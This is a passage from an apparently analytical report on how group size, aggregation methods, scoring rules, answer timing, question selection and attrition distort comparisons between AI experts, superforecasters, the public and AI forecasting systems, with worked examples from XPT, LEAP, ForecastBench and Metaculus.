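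*b* + (*u₁* + … + *uₙ*)/*n*

Squaring this gives *b*², a cross term, and the square of the average deviation. The cross term is zero in expectation because the deviations average zero. The variance of a sum of *n* independent deviations is *n*σ², and dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*². The expected squared error is therefore

*b*² + σ²/*n*

The average forecast's expected Brier score exceeds the best possible one by this same amount. If σ is 0.2, individual variation adds 0.008 with five members and 0.0005 with 80. The larger group's score is therefore better by 0.0075 purely because of its size, which is more than a third of the 0.02 lead described in earlier sections as worth detecting.

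That advantage can hide a real difference. Suppose experts share a bias of 0.05 and generalists a bias of 0.10, and σ is 0.2 in both groups:

| Members averaged | Experts' squared error | Generalists' squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0425 | 0.0500 |
| 5 | 0.0105 | 0.0180 |
| 80 | 0.0030 | 0.0105 |

Experts are better by 0.0075 at every size. But a study with five experts and 80 generalists would find a tie, at 0.0105 each.

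Group sizes vary widely in real studies. LEAP's public panel is more than 20 times as large as its group of superforecasters. For ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues scored the median of each human group. They recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, but only about eight superforecasters answered the average question, and only three answered some. With a σ of 0.2, averaging three answers leaves 0.013 of individual variation. Having fewer answers puts superforecasters at a disadvantage, so it can't explain a superforecaster lead over the public on that benchmark, though it might shrink one.

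Researchers can correct for size by resampling:

1. Choose a group size, such as ten.
2. Draw ten people at random from each group, and combine each ten's forecasts on every question.
3. Score both combined forecasts and record the difference.
4. Repeat a few thousand times with new draws and average the differences.

It's better to draw people at random and keep all of each person's forecasts than to draw forecasts separately for each question, because one person's errors tend to be correlated across questions. Repeated draws remove the effect of group size, but they don't add outcomes to score the forecasts against.

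Repeating the exercise at several sample sizes also shows why a group does well. Suppose single members average a Brier score of 0.160 and random groups of five average 0.128. Going from one member to five should remove four-fifths of σ², so σ² is 0.032/0.8 = 0.04, and a very large group would score about 0.120. If two groups' scores converge as the samples grow, the groups differ mainly in individual noise, which averaging removes. A gap that remains in large samples comes from shared bias or from differences in what the groups know.

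Sometimes it is right to compare groups of different sizes. If a ministry can hire 80 generalists for the price of five experts, it should compare 80 generalists with five experts, but it shouldn't conclude from the result that a single generalist forecasts as well as a single expert.

### Median, log odds and extremising

The method of combining forecasts can also reverse the order of two groups. Let the five members of group A give an event 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%, while everyone in group B says 8%:

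| Method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.6% | 8% |
| Median | 5% | 8% |
| Mean of log odds | 6.1% | 8% |
| Mean of log odds × 1.5 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

If the event happens, group A wins on the mean and group B wins on the other three. If it doesn't, the results are reversed.

The mean gives a lot of influence to the member who said 50%. The median doesn't depend on how far out that forecast is, which limits the effect of typing errors and wild guesses but would also limit the influence of the one person who had noticed something important. Averaging the log odds gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100%. If the lowest member of group A had said 0.1% instead of 1%, the mean would fall only from 13.6% to 13.4%, but the log-odds average would fall from 6.1% to 4.0%. A single forecast of 0% would make the result 0%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability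 Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) avoided this by changing 0% to 0.1% and 100% to 99.9% before combining superforecasters' answers.

The last row of the table is an example of extremising, which means pushing a combined forecast away from 50%. This can help because each member may hold different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both pieces would multiply the two odds of 7 to 3 to get 49 to 9, or 84%. If both people had read the same article, however, 70% would be right and extremising would make the forecast worse.

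The right amount of extremising depends on how much evidence a group's members share. Superforecasters who have discussed a question as a team may need less than experts who answered alone, so applying the same factor to both could favour one group. Choosing each group's factor after the outcomes are known would make both look more accurate than they are. Researchers can instead estimate a separate factor for each group from earlier questions, or not extremise at all.

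Extremising also helps only if the group is on the right side of 50%. On XPT's MATH question, both groups' forecasts were already too low, and multiplying the log odds by 1.5 would have cut the superforecasters' forecast from 9.3% to 3.2% and the experts' from 21.4% to 12.4%.

Weighting people by past accuracy is another way to improve a combined forecast. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that how to extend this to long-range questions is an open problem. Weighting would also favour superforecasters in a comparison if they were the only group with track records.

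Combining a group's forecasts, even by just taking the median, can improve accuracy by much more than the difference between groups. In XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking medians brought a gain of about one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. The gap between XPT's groups was only 0.18. The same forecasts would have put the experts far ahead if their median had been compared with the typical superforecaster, and the superforecasters far ahead if their median had been compared with the typical expert.

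### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

A well-known claim about superforecasters rests on a mismatch of this kind. It holds that they beat American intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had classified information. David Ignatius gave a version of the figure in a Washington Post column in November 2013. People later defended the claim by citing an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues.

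Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, examined that study in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. It gave the analysts an error score of 0.23 and the Good Judgment Project 0.15, about 35% lower. The project, led by Mellers and Tetlock, first identified superforecasters.

The analysts' forecast was the price in a prediction market on a classified government network. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that the market drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, who traded points instead of money. The Good Judgment Project's forecast came from an algorithm that took the latest answers from selected participants in its polls, weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, and extremised the result (moved it closer to 0% or 100%). Goldstein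 and colleagues had also chosen this method because it scored best of those they tried, though they replied that several others scored within 2% of it.

The same study also made two comparisons using simpler methods. The Good Judgment Project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Whether the project's forecasters beat, matched or trailed the analysts therefore depended on how the researchers combined the forecasts.

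The scoring rule was also a problem. The study averaged the daily Brier scores for each question and then averaged across questions. If an event happens on the first day, that day's forecast determines the whole score for the question, but otherwise it may be one of a hundred forecasts in the average. A forecast therefore counts most when the event is about to happen, so forecasters can gain by reporting a slightly higher probability than they believe. Leech and Yagudin point out that the project's poll participants had this incentive, while traders in the two markets faced a different rule.

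Tim Oliver, a reader of the review, pointed out that the winning algorithm drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin at first defended the "superforecaster" label by quoting Mellers and colleagues, who wrote in a 2017 paper that superforecasters had beaten the analysts by roughly 30%. Good Judgment then confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin corrected the review and said they knew of no research comparing superforecasters with the analysts' market.

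Oliver also doubted that anyone could say how much of the gap came from the algorithm. The project's participants received gift cards, for instance, and analysts may have trusted secret information too much. Yagudin conceded that the evidence supported little more than "likely partly". His reason was that the project's own market drew on a similar pool of people and had no clear lead over the analysts. That seems right. The result suggests that the algorithm explains a large part of the gap, but it doesn't measure how large.

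Another commenter, Christian Ruhl, questioned whether the analysts were experts on the questions they were forecasting, since a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the research in the review didn't include superforecasters, and argued for combining them with experts instead of treating the two as competitors.

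A year later, Leech and Yagudin returned to the claim in the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023). They wrote that a fair comparison gave the amateurs a 10% advantage, which was not statistically significant. They still thought the best forecasters were probably at least 10% better than experts without training in probabilities. Their earlier review had found only one study, unpublished, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. In that study, the forecasters led by about 3%.

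The 35% figure is still useful to an agency choosing between two complete systems. Samotin and colleagues use it this way, and add that polls are easier to run than markets. But the agency might get much of the same benefit by polling its own analysts and using the better algorithm.

### When forecasters compete for prizes

A proper rule encourages honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score. Someone who wants to finish first can do better by exaggerating. Suppose two people both believe an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both say 70%, they split the prize. If one says 71%, she wins the whole prize whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

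A forecaster who wants to finish first has an incentive to report probabilities she doesn't believe, and more rivals strengthen that incentive. If a hundred others give honest forecasts spread between 50% and 90%, she can win a single-question contest only by going above 90% or below 50%. The incentive is weaker over many questions, but she still gains from giving forecasts that differ from her rivals'. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed a contest between two forecasters who care about both their score and their rank. They found that a competitive forecaster should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than she believes.

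Exaggerating forecasts to gain rank can distort a comparison if one group cares more about rank than the other. In the geopolitical tournament, forecasters got $150 for taking part regardless of accuracy, but a leaderboard displayed the Brier scores of the top 20. Superforecasters had earned their title through such rankings. An AI researcher who answers a survey for a flat fee has less reason to exaggerate or to make an effort.

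Exaggeration could make superforecasters' individual scores worse than if they had reported their real beliefs. Its effect on their combined forecast is harder to predict, because exaggerating is similar to extremising (moving an average forecast closer to 0% or 100%) and may even help. So a study with prizes for the top few forecasters might find that experts do better as individuals and superforecasters do better as a group, but neither result would show what people believed.

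The simplest fix is to pay each person based on their own score under a proper rule. If the budget is fixed, organisers can use the method in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, which pays each person according to how far their score is above the average of everyone else's. A person's own forecast doesn't affect that average, so forecasting honestly is still the best strategy.

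The same idea works for a single prize if organisers award it by lottery. With *n* contestants, give each one a chance of winning equal to

(1 + her score − the average of the others' scores)/*n*

where the score is 1 minus her mean Brier score. The chances add up to 1, and each contestant maximises hers by being honest. The price is that skill makes little difference to who wins. In a field of ten, a perfect forecaster whose rivals all score 0.8 would have a 12% chance of the prize, against 10% for a blind draw. Paying for scores directly seems better unless the organisers particularly want a winner to announce.

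### What to fix in advance and what to publish

Every choice in this section gives researchers a chance to pick a winner, even without meaning to. Before any outcome is known, they should write down:

- the main scoring rule, the decision it is meant to serve, and the number that will replace forecasts of 0% and 100%;
- the scale for errors on each numerical question;
- one method of combining forecasts, with any weights or extremising factors taken from earlier questions;
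- the group size for the main comparison;
- how they will pay participants.

For most AI questions, a sensible default is the Brier score of the median forecast from random groups of equal size, without extremising. The log score should be the main measure only if the study is about rare events and participants knew when they answered that it would be used.

The published results should give the Brier and log scores side by side for the average member, for random groups of five and 20, and for each full group. They should also show whether the same group wins with the mean forecast as with the median. If the individual forecasts were published too, readers could check other scoring rules and ways of averaging.

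If the experts lead on the log score but trail on the Brier score, researchers should recompute both scores without the question that contributed most to the log-score gap. If the experts' lead disappears, it depended on one event. A government worried about rare disasters might still prefer the group that anticipated that event, but it would be relying on a single success.

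## Groups that answered at different times or answered different questions

A group that answers after the others has an advantage under any scoring rule, because it has seen more news. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance today and expects news tomorrow that will move her to either 50% or 10%, with equal probability. If she is well calibrated, a forecast of *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). Today's forecast has an expected score of 0.21. Tomorrow's will have one of either 0.25 or 0.09, which averages 0.17. Waiting a day improves her expected score by 0.04, twice the lead that earlier sections treated as worth detecting, though she is no better at forecasting. In general, the expected gain from waiting equals the average squared change in the forecast.

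A prediction market's price is a running forecast, so comparing prices from different dates measures the gain from answering later. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compared prices taken ten days apart for 3,175 resolved questions from ForecastBench. The older prices had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer ones 0.0767, an improvement of about 0.008.

AI can change a lot in a few weeks, which helps forecasters who answer later, mainly when the change is a surprise, such as a new model that brings several months of expected progress at once. A steady trend gives them little advantage because early forecasters can allow for it. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026)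 estimated that the horizon at 50% reliability has doubled every 131 days since 2023. An early forecaster could use that rate to predict growth of about 12% over three weeks.

LEAP shows how far forecasts about AI can move. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute reports these average forecasts:

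| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |

Experts were ahead by 0.36 in the first survey and by 0.17 in the second. A researcher who compared the experts' first answers with the superforecasters' second answers would find almost no gap. Comparing the superforecasters' first answers with the experts' second answers would give a gap of 0.56, more than three times the gap in the second survey.

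### The task-length forecast of spring 2026

The same problem can arise within a single survey. LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked for the longest 80%-reliability time horizon that any AI model would achieve on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

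On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone who answered in the last four days could have known that the year-end figure was unlikely to be lower. The Forecasting Research Institute reports one survey window for all three groups and doesn't say when each group answered. At least half of the public's forecasts were at or below 3 hours, so those people had probably answered before the announcement or hadn't heard about it. The other two groups' medians don't indicate whether those forecasters knew about the result.

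A few late answers could explain the whole gap between experts and superforecasters. Suppose people who hadn't seen the new result gave forecasts spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.8 hours, and people who had seen it gave forecasts 1.1 hours higher. The median would be 3.4 hours if nobody in the group had seen the result, and 3.5 hours if one in ten had, which is about six of LEAP's roughly 60 superforecasters.

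The survey also asked when a model would first manage eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. A few late answers would be much less likely to produce gaps this large.

The year-end question can't resolve until 2026 is over. If the final figure is above 3.45 hours, the superforecasters' median will be the closest, but its error will be at most six minutes smaller than the experts'. Such a small difference would be weak evidence that the superforecasters are better forecasters, even if everyone had answered at the same time.

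The result will also depend on what METR measures and how. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may measure a model some time after its release, or not at all. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. If no other model did better, a 55% increase would raise the Mythos figure from 3.1 hours to 4.8 and make the superforecasters' median the closest, while a 35% decrease would lower it to 2.0 hours and make the public's median the closest.

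METR published another update in November 2026. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. The resolution rule therefore needs to specify which version of the test counts.

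### Putting the groups on the same date

Organisers can avoid most of this by inviting every group on the same day, recording when each answer arrives and closing the survey within a few days. If news breaks while the survey is open, they can limit the comparison to answers that came before it. The Forecasting Research Institute could limit the comparison this way for the task-length question if it kept the submission times.

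If the groups answered over several weeks, researchers can compare experts and superforecasters who answered on the same day, then average the differences across days. This works only if the groups' response dates overlap. If every expert answered in April and every superforecaster in May, researchers can't separate the effect of the date from the effect of the group. Assigning invitation dates at random within each group would ensure overlap and also show how much a week's delay changes the forecasts.

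It also helps to publish what forecasters knew when they answered. Epoch AI did this for five benchmarks related to AI research, listing the score at the time of the forecast beside the median forecast and the outcome. On LEAP's question, a forecast of 3.4 hours meant a rise of 1.9 hours from the best known result when made in April, but only 0.3 hours when made on 9 May.

### Adjusting for different questions

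Groups that answer different questions are also hard to compare, because one may have had easier questions. The usual repair is to treat each score as a sum:

score = overall average + forecaster effect + question effect + luck

The forecaster effect is how much better or worse a forecaster (or group) does than average on the same questions. The question effect is how hard the question was for everyone. Researchers find the effects that best fit all the scores, then compare the forecaster effects.

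In this example, group A skipped an easy question and group B skipped a hard one. The figures are Brier scores:

| Question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not answered | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.37 | not answered |
| Raw mean | 0.203 | 0.117 |
| Adjusted mean | 0.158 | 0.188 |

Group A did better than group B by 0.03 on both of the questions they shared, even though B's raw mean is much better. The model assumes that A would also have been 0.03 better on the other two questions, which gives A an estimated score of 0.02 on question 1 and B an estimated score of 0.40 on question 4. A then has the better average across all four questions.

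With only two groups, the comparison depends entirely on the questions they share. Two groups that share no questions can still be compared through other forecasters. If A beat C by 0.05 on one set of questions and C beat B by 0.02 on another, the model's estimate of A's lead over B is 0.07. But the error grows with each comparison in the chain. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors are independent, a chain of two has a standard error of 0.028 and a chain of four has 0.04, which is twice the lead researchers might be trying to detect.

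The model also assumes that a group's advantage is the same on every question. If experts are better on AI benchmarks and superforecasters are better on regulation, the estimated forecaster effect will depend on which kind of question both groups happened to answer.

Skipping questions causes a worse problem, because adjusting for difficulty doesn't always remove it. Suppose two equally good forecasters each know a lot about half of all questions, with no relation between the two halves. They score 0.05 on questions they know about and 0.25 on the rest. The first answers everything and averages 0.15, while the second answers only the questions he knows about and averages 0.05. The first also averages 0.15 on the questions the second chose, so those questions don't look unusually easy, and the adjusted scores still put the second ahead by 0.10.

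Researchers can prevent this by requiring an answer to every question or by assigning questions at random. ForecastBench requires AI systems to answer at least 95% of questions, according to Dominus, and counts any missing forecast as 50%.

### ForecastBench and its 2024 human baseline

ForecastBench, the best-known test of this kind of adjustment, shows what happens when a study has to compare groups that answered two years apart. It compares AI systems with people, mostly on subjects other than AI, so it provides little evidence on whether AI experts or superforecasters are better at forecasting AI.

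The ForecastBench (2025) leaderboard first scored people and language models on the same questions, 422 generated from datasets and 76 from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024. AI systems have kept answering new questions since then, but the superforecasters' answers still date from that round.

As of October 2025, the best language model on the leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. The two had answered no questions in common, so the comparison depended entirely on other models that linked the rounds, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

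In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The best was from the company Cassi AI, whose system searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. The test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, so a difference as large as the observed one would often occur by chance if they were equally accurate. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't establish equality, for the reasons given in the section on sample size, and the institute said that parity was not proven. It also warned that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

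Others have repeated the claim without the caveats. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions, and gives ForecastBench as an example.

ForecastBench compares forecasters from different years in two ways. For questions generated from datasets, it uses the model above, with forecaster and question effects. For questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which it calls market questions, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the market's forecast and subtracts that from each forecaster's score. According to Dominus, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. On those questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score, on later questions, was −0.0220.

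Cassi was therefore ahead by 0.0047. Dominus's confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that difference, so luck could easily explain the lead. Those 57 questions also make up half of the superforecasters' overall score, because ForecastBench weights the two kinds of question equally.

Subtracting the market's error works only if the market is equally hard to beat in both periods. If prices became more accurate between 2024 and 2026, perhaps because AI systems had started trading, beating them by 0.02 would be more impressive in 2026 than in 2024.

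Dominus also found that the adjustment was too generous on hard questions. When the market's Brier score was worse by 0.10, the average forecaster's was worse by only about 0.067, yet ForecastBench subtracts the full 0.10. Forecasters who got hard questions would therefore look better than they should. However, correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions improved their adjusted score by only 0.0006.

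The published scores have also caused confusion because they can change even when nobody's forecasts do. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August on the Brier Index, where higher is better. To calculate the index, ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its market questions back to the adjusted score, and that average had risen by 37%. Someone comparing the superforecasters' April score with Cassi's August score of 76.6 would wrongly conclude that the superforecasters were still well ahead.

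### Good Judgment's objection

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, complains that the AI systems on ForecastBench are being compared with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024. It says the superforecasters in that round had to answer many questions under severe time pressure, worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are normally essential to how they work. Good Judgment uses at least 16 superforecasters per question in a basic client project, twice the average number on ForecastBench.

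Much of this is fair, despite the company's commercial interest. ForecastBench can show that an AI system in 2026 is about as accurate as the median of a small crowd of superforecasters in 2024, who mostly didn't work together. But it doesn't measure how the system would do against a team that updated its forecasts every week and used the latest AI tools. It also compares a single AI system with a crowd of humans, which is a separate problem covered in the previous section.

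Good Judgment also points out that AI developers now know what kinds of dataset questions ForecastBench includes. The superforecasters saw those questions for the first time in 2024, but a company can spend months preparing its system for them. Adjusting for difficulty would not remove this advantage, because the questions haven't become easier.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The round would replace the old baseline and give people and current AI systems the same questions again. Good Judgment expects little improvement if the new round uses the same format.

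### Prices that forecasters could copy

ForecastBench also gave forecasters the market's price when they answered market questions. GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. Since market prices are fairly accurate, a forecaster can score well by copying them. Good Judgment objects that the institute hasn't examined whether the latest systems also copy the price.

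But the superforecasters could copy the market prices too. Dominus found that the human version of the test included the prices for all 90 of its market questions, and some superforecasters referred to them in their explanations.

Copying the market price also isn't enough to match Cassi. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who copied every price would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, while superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Of 527 entries tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

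There may still be a difference in timing. The prices that forecasters saw were ten days old by the deadline, but an AI system that can search the web could look up newer ones. The ten days made an average difference of 0.008, which is more than Cassi's lead of 0.0047. Cassi's system could therefore have led only because it used current prices while the superforecasters relied on the old ones. Nobody has shown that this happened, because outside developers don't publish what information their systems use.

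A better test measures how much information a forecaster adds to the market price. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, predicted outcomes from the price alone, then checked how much the log score improved when it added a forecaster's prediction. Language models improved the score by about 0.001, compared with about 0.09 for superforecasters.

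That is a large difference, but the human figure comes from one round and 56 questions. The researchers, who develop forecasting systems themselves, use it to check their method, not to estimate how good superforecasters are in general. Their AI result is for language models that the benchmark's organisers ran. Systems submitted by outside developers, the category that includes Cassi's, did modestly better, but the researchers call this evidence fragile.

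### Live contests at Metaculus

The cleanest solution is to make everyone answer the same questions at the same time. Metaculus does this in its FutureEval tournaments, which set AI bots against its professional forecasters, people it selects for their record on the site. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes how the spring 2026 tournament worked:

1. Each week, Metaculus drew a random sample of the bots' upcoming questions and gave it to ten professionals as well.
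2. The professionals had three days to answer each question. They could see and discuss each other's forecasts, but the bots couldn't see them.
3. The bots answered during the last hour and a half of those three days.
4. Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood when the question closed.

This left 99 questions that both sides had answered. Metaculus chose its team of ten bots by their results on other questions, so luck in the contest itself didn't affect which bots it picked. It then combined the ten bots' forecasts using the same method it used for the ten professionals' forecasts.

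The timing still wasn't quite equal. A professional who answered on the first day and never came back had information up to three days older than the bots'. But the professionals had more time to think and could learn from each other. These differences seem small compared with a two-year gap.

The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.0, so they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25, or about 1% less. The 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so 99 questions were enough to rule out a deficit close to the previous year's. In Wilson's summer 2026 results, mentioned in the first section, the average was −0.26.

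The questions and the bots changed from season to season. But each season's score compares two teams on the same questions, so easier questions alone wouldn't make the bots appear to catch up. The result fits ForecastBench's finding that the best AI systems and skilled forecasters are now close, and it doesn't depend on forecasts from 2024.

An AI also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported. That is a separate contest with hundreds of entrants, so luck has more influence on who wins. Telling the Future, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such wins as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests.

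Developers can test a system much faster on past events than in a live contest, but the system may have learned the outcomes from its training data or a web search. This is the most extreme form of the timing problem. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus says that most claims of bots matching the best humans came from such tests and that large live tests haven't reliably reproduced those results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also describes questions about the future as the ideal test, despite the wait.

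AI experts and superforecasters could compete under the same rules, where each question stays open for three days and the forecasts standing at the close count towards the score. At 99 questions a season, they would need five seasons to reach the 441 questions calculated earlier. Metaculus can finish a season in months because its questions resolve within months. The same design would take far longer for forecasts about 2030.

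## Who takes part, who drops out and how hard they try

Experts and superforecasters could answer the same questions during the same three days and still be poorly matched groups, because only the superforecasters had to forecast well to qualify. If the superforecasters do better, this selection may be part of the reason.

### Accuracy and credentials

Suppose that four groups of people would get these average Brier scores on AI questions:

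| | No background in AI | Background in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not chosen for accuracy | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Chosen for accuracy | 0.16 | 0.13 |

XPT and LEAP both compare superforecasters (0.16) with experts who have credentials but no forecasting record (0.17). Knowing about AI improves the score by 0.03 in either row, but choosing people for accuracy improves it by 0.04. The experts therefore score 0.01 worse, which can make knowledge of AI look unhelpful. To separate the two effects, a study must also include either experts chosen for accuracy or people with neither qualification.

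Choosing experts for accuracy takes more data than it might seem, because some of the people with the best scores were lucky, and their luck won't last. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Let *S* be the variance in skill between forecasters and *L* the variance that luck adds to a forecaster's score on one question. Over *n* independent questions, the variance of average scores is *S* + *L*/*n*, so the share that comes from skill is

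*r* = *S*/(*S* + *L*/*n*) = *n*/(*n* + *L*/*S*)

Someone who beats the average by 0.06 should expect to beat it by *r* × 0.06 on new questions. If *L* is 20 times *S*, then *r* is a half after 20 questions and three-quarters after 60. A group of experts chosen by their scores on 20 questions would therefore lose half its apparent lead, and a group chosen by their scores on 60 would lose a quarter.

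LEAP's 339 experts are a small pool for selecting top forecasters. Most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a year, and applying that rule to LEAP would leave seven people. Taking the top 10% would leave 34, which is enough for a steady median.

The superforecasters' record in geopolitics has already passed this test, but they could lose part of their advantage when the subject changes to AI. If skill at forecasting geopolitics correlates at 0.5 with skill at forecasting AI, someone two standard deviations above average at geopolitics should be only about one above average at AI. Selecting both the experts and the generalists by their record on AI questions would avoid that problem.

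### How XPT found its experts

XPT's organisers recruited through an open call. They contacted organisations that work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), university departments and company research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. The call asked for people who had studied such risks, formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. At the minimum hours, the lowest payment comes to about $40 to $55 an hour, which probably didn't attract many senior AI researchers.

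Hundreds of people expressed interest in XPT. Two analysts independently classified them using their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements after a group discussion. Of the 80 experts they chose, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and nine in climate. The other 15 studied long-run risks in general. Any comparison of AI experts with superforecasters on XPT's AI questions can therefore include at most 32 AI experts.

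The call attracted many experts who were already involved in effective altruism or work on existential risk. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the tournament report as saying that about 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI. The experts were also more likely to have spent over 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk (44%, compared with 11% of superforecasters). People who choose to work on a danger may well have thought it likely before they knew much about it.

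Some participants doubted the "expert" label. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, who noticed nobody "with substantial expertise in machine learning" and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. But he dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants. Another participant recalls a team of about a dozen, and a team that size would have had only two AI experts on average. The organisers say their sample included well-published researchers from leading AI labs, and McCluskey may not have met them.

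The superforecaster label also drew complaints. One participant wrote online that the tournament seemed to have counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't one, and another thought the organisers hadn't been very strict. These are only anecdotes, but mislabelling would make the two groups look more alike than they are. If a share *m* of each group really belongs in the other, the measured gap is (1 − 2*m*) times the true one. With 10% mislabelled on each side, a true lead of 0.02 would be measured as 0.016, and detecting it would take about 690 questions instead of 441.

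According to another commenter on the announcement, the tournament report warns that the people who signed up can't be taken as representative of experts in their fields. Nobody can use a response rate to measure how unrepresentative they were, because an open call leaves no record of the qualified people who saw the advertisement and ignored it.

### When half the experts leave

The same commenter says 51% of XPT's experts and 19% of its superforecasters dropped out. If those rates apply to everyone the tournament counted, about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters finished. Morris, writing with FRI about plans for a second tournament, lists recruiting busy professionals and keeping them through "a demanding multi-month marathon" among the practical lessons of the first.

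The commenter also suggests that the experts who joined and stayed may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Superforecasters already see themselves as people who spend their spare time on forecasting tournaments, but doing so is a much stranger choice for a working scientist. Personality tests could check this explanation by showing whether experts scored higher than superforecasters on openness and whether the participants most worried about AI scored highest.

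The idea is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and it may apply more to forecasts for 2100 than to the ones researchers have scored. The participants who were most and least worried about AI mostly agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. An unusually open-minded group of experts could therefore give high estimates of extinction risk without being much better or worse at predicting a benchmark score.

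Drop-out can still change which group appears more accurate. Suppose that the 49% of experts who stayed have an average Brier score of 0.15, and the 81% of superforecasters who stayed have 0.16. The leavers' scores are unknown, but suppose that they would have averaged somewhere between 0.10 and 0.30. The possible averages for the full groups are then:

| | If leavers would have scored 0.10 | If leavers would have scored 0.30 |
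|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.49 × 0.15 + 0.51 × 0.10 = 0.125 | 0.49 × 0.15 + 0.51 × 0.30 = 0.227 |
| Superforecasters | 0.81 × 0.16 + 0.19 × 0.10 = 0.149 | 0.81 × 0.16 + 0.19 × 0.30 = 0.187 |

The ranges overlap, so either group could be better. Because the experts had far more leavers, it wouldn't take an extreme assumption to reverse the order. The superforecasters would be ahead if leavers in both groups would have scored just over 0.03 worse than the people who stayed. Leavers might well have scored worse if they left because they had lost interest, but they might have scored better if the people with the least time were the ones in most demand.

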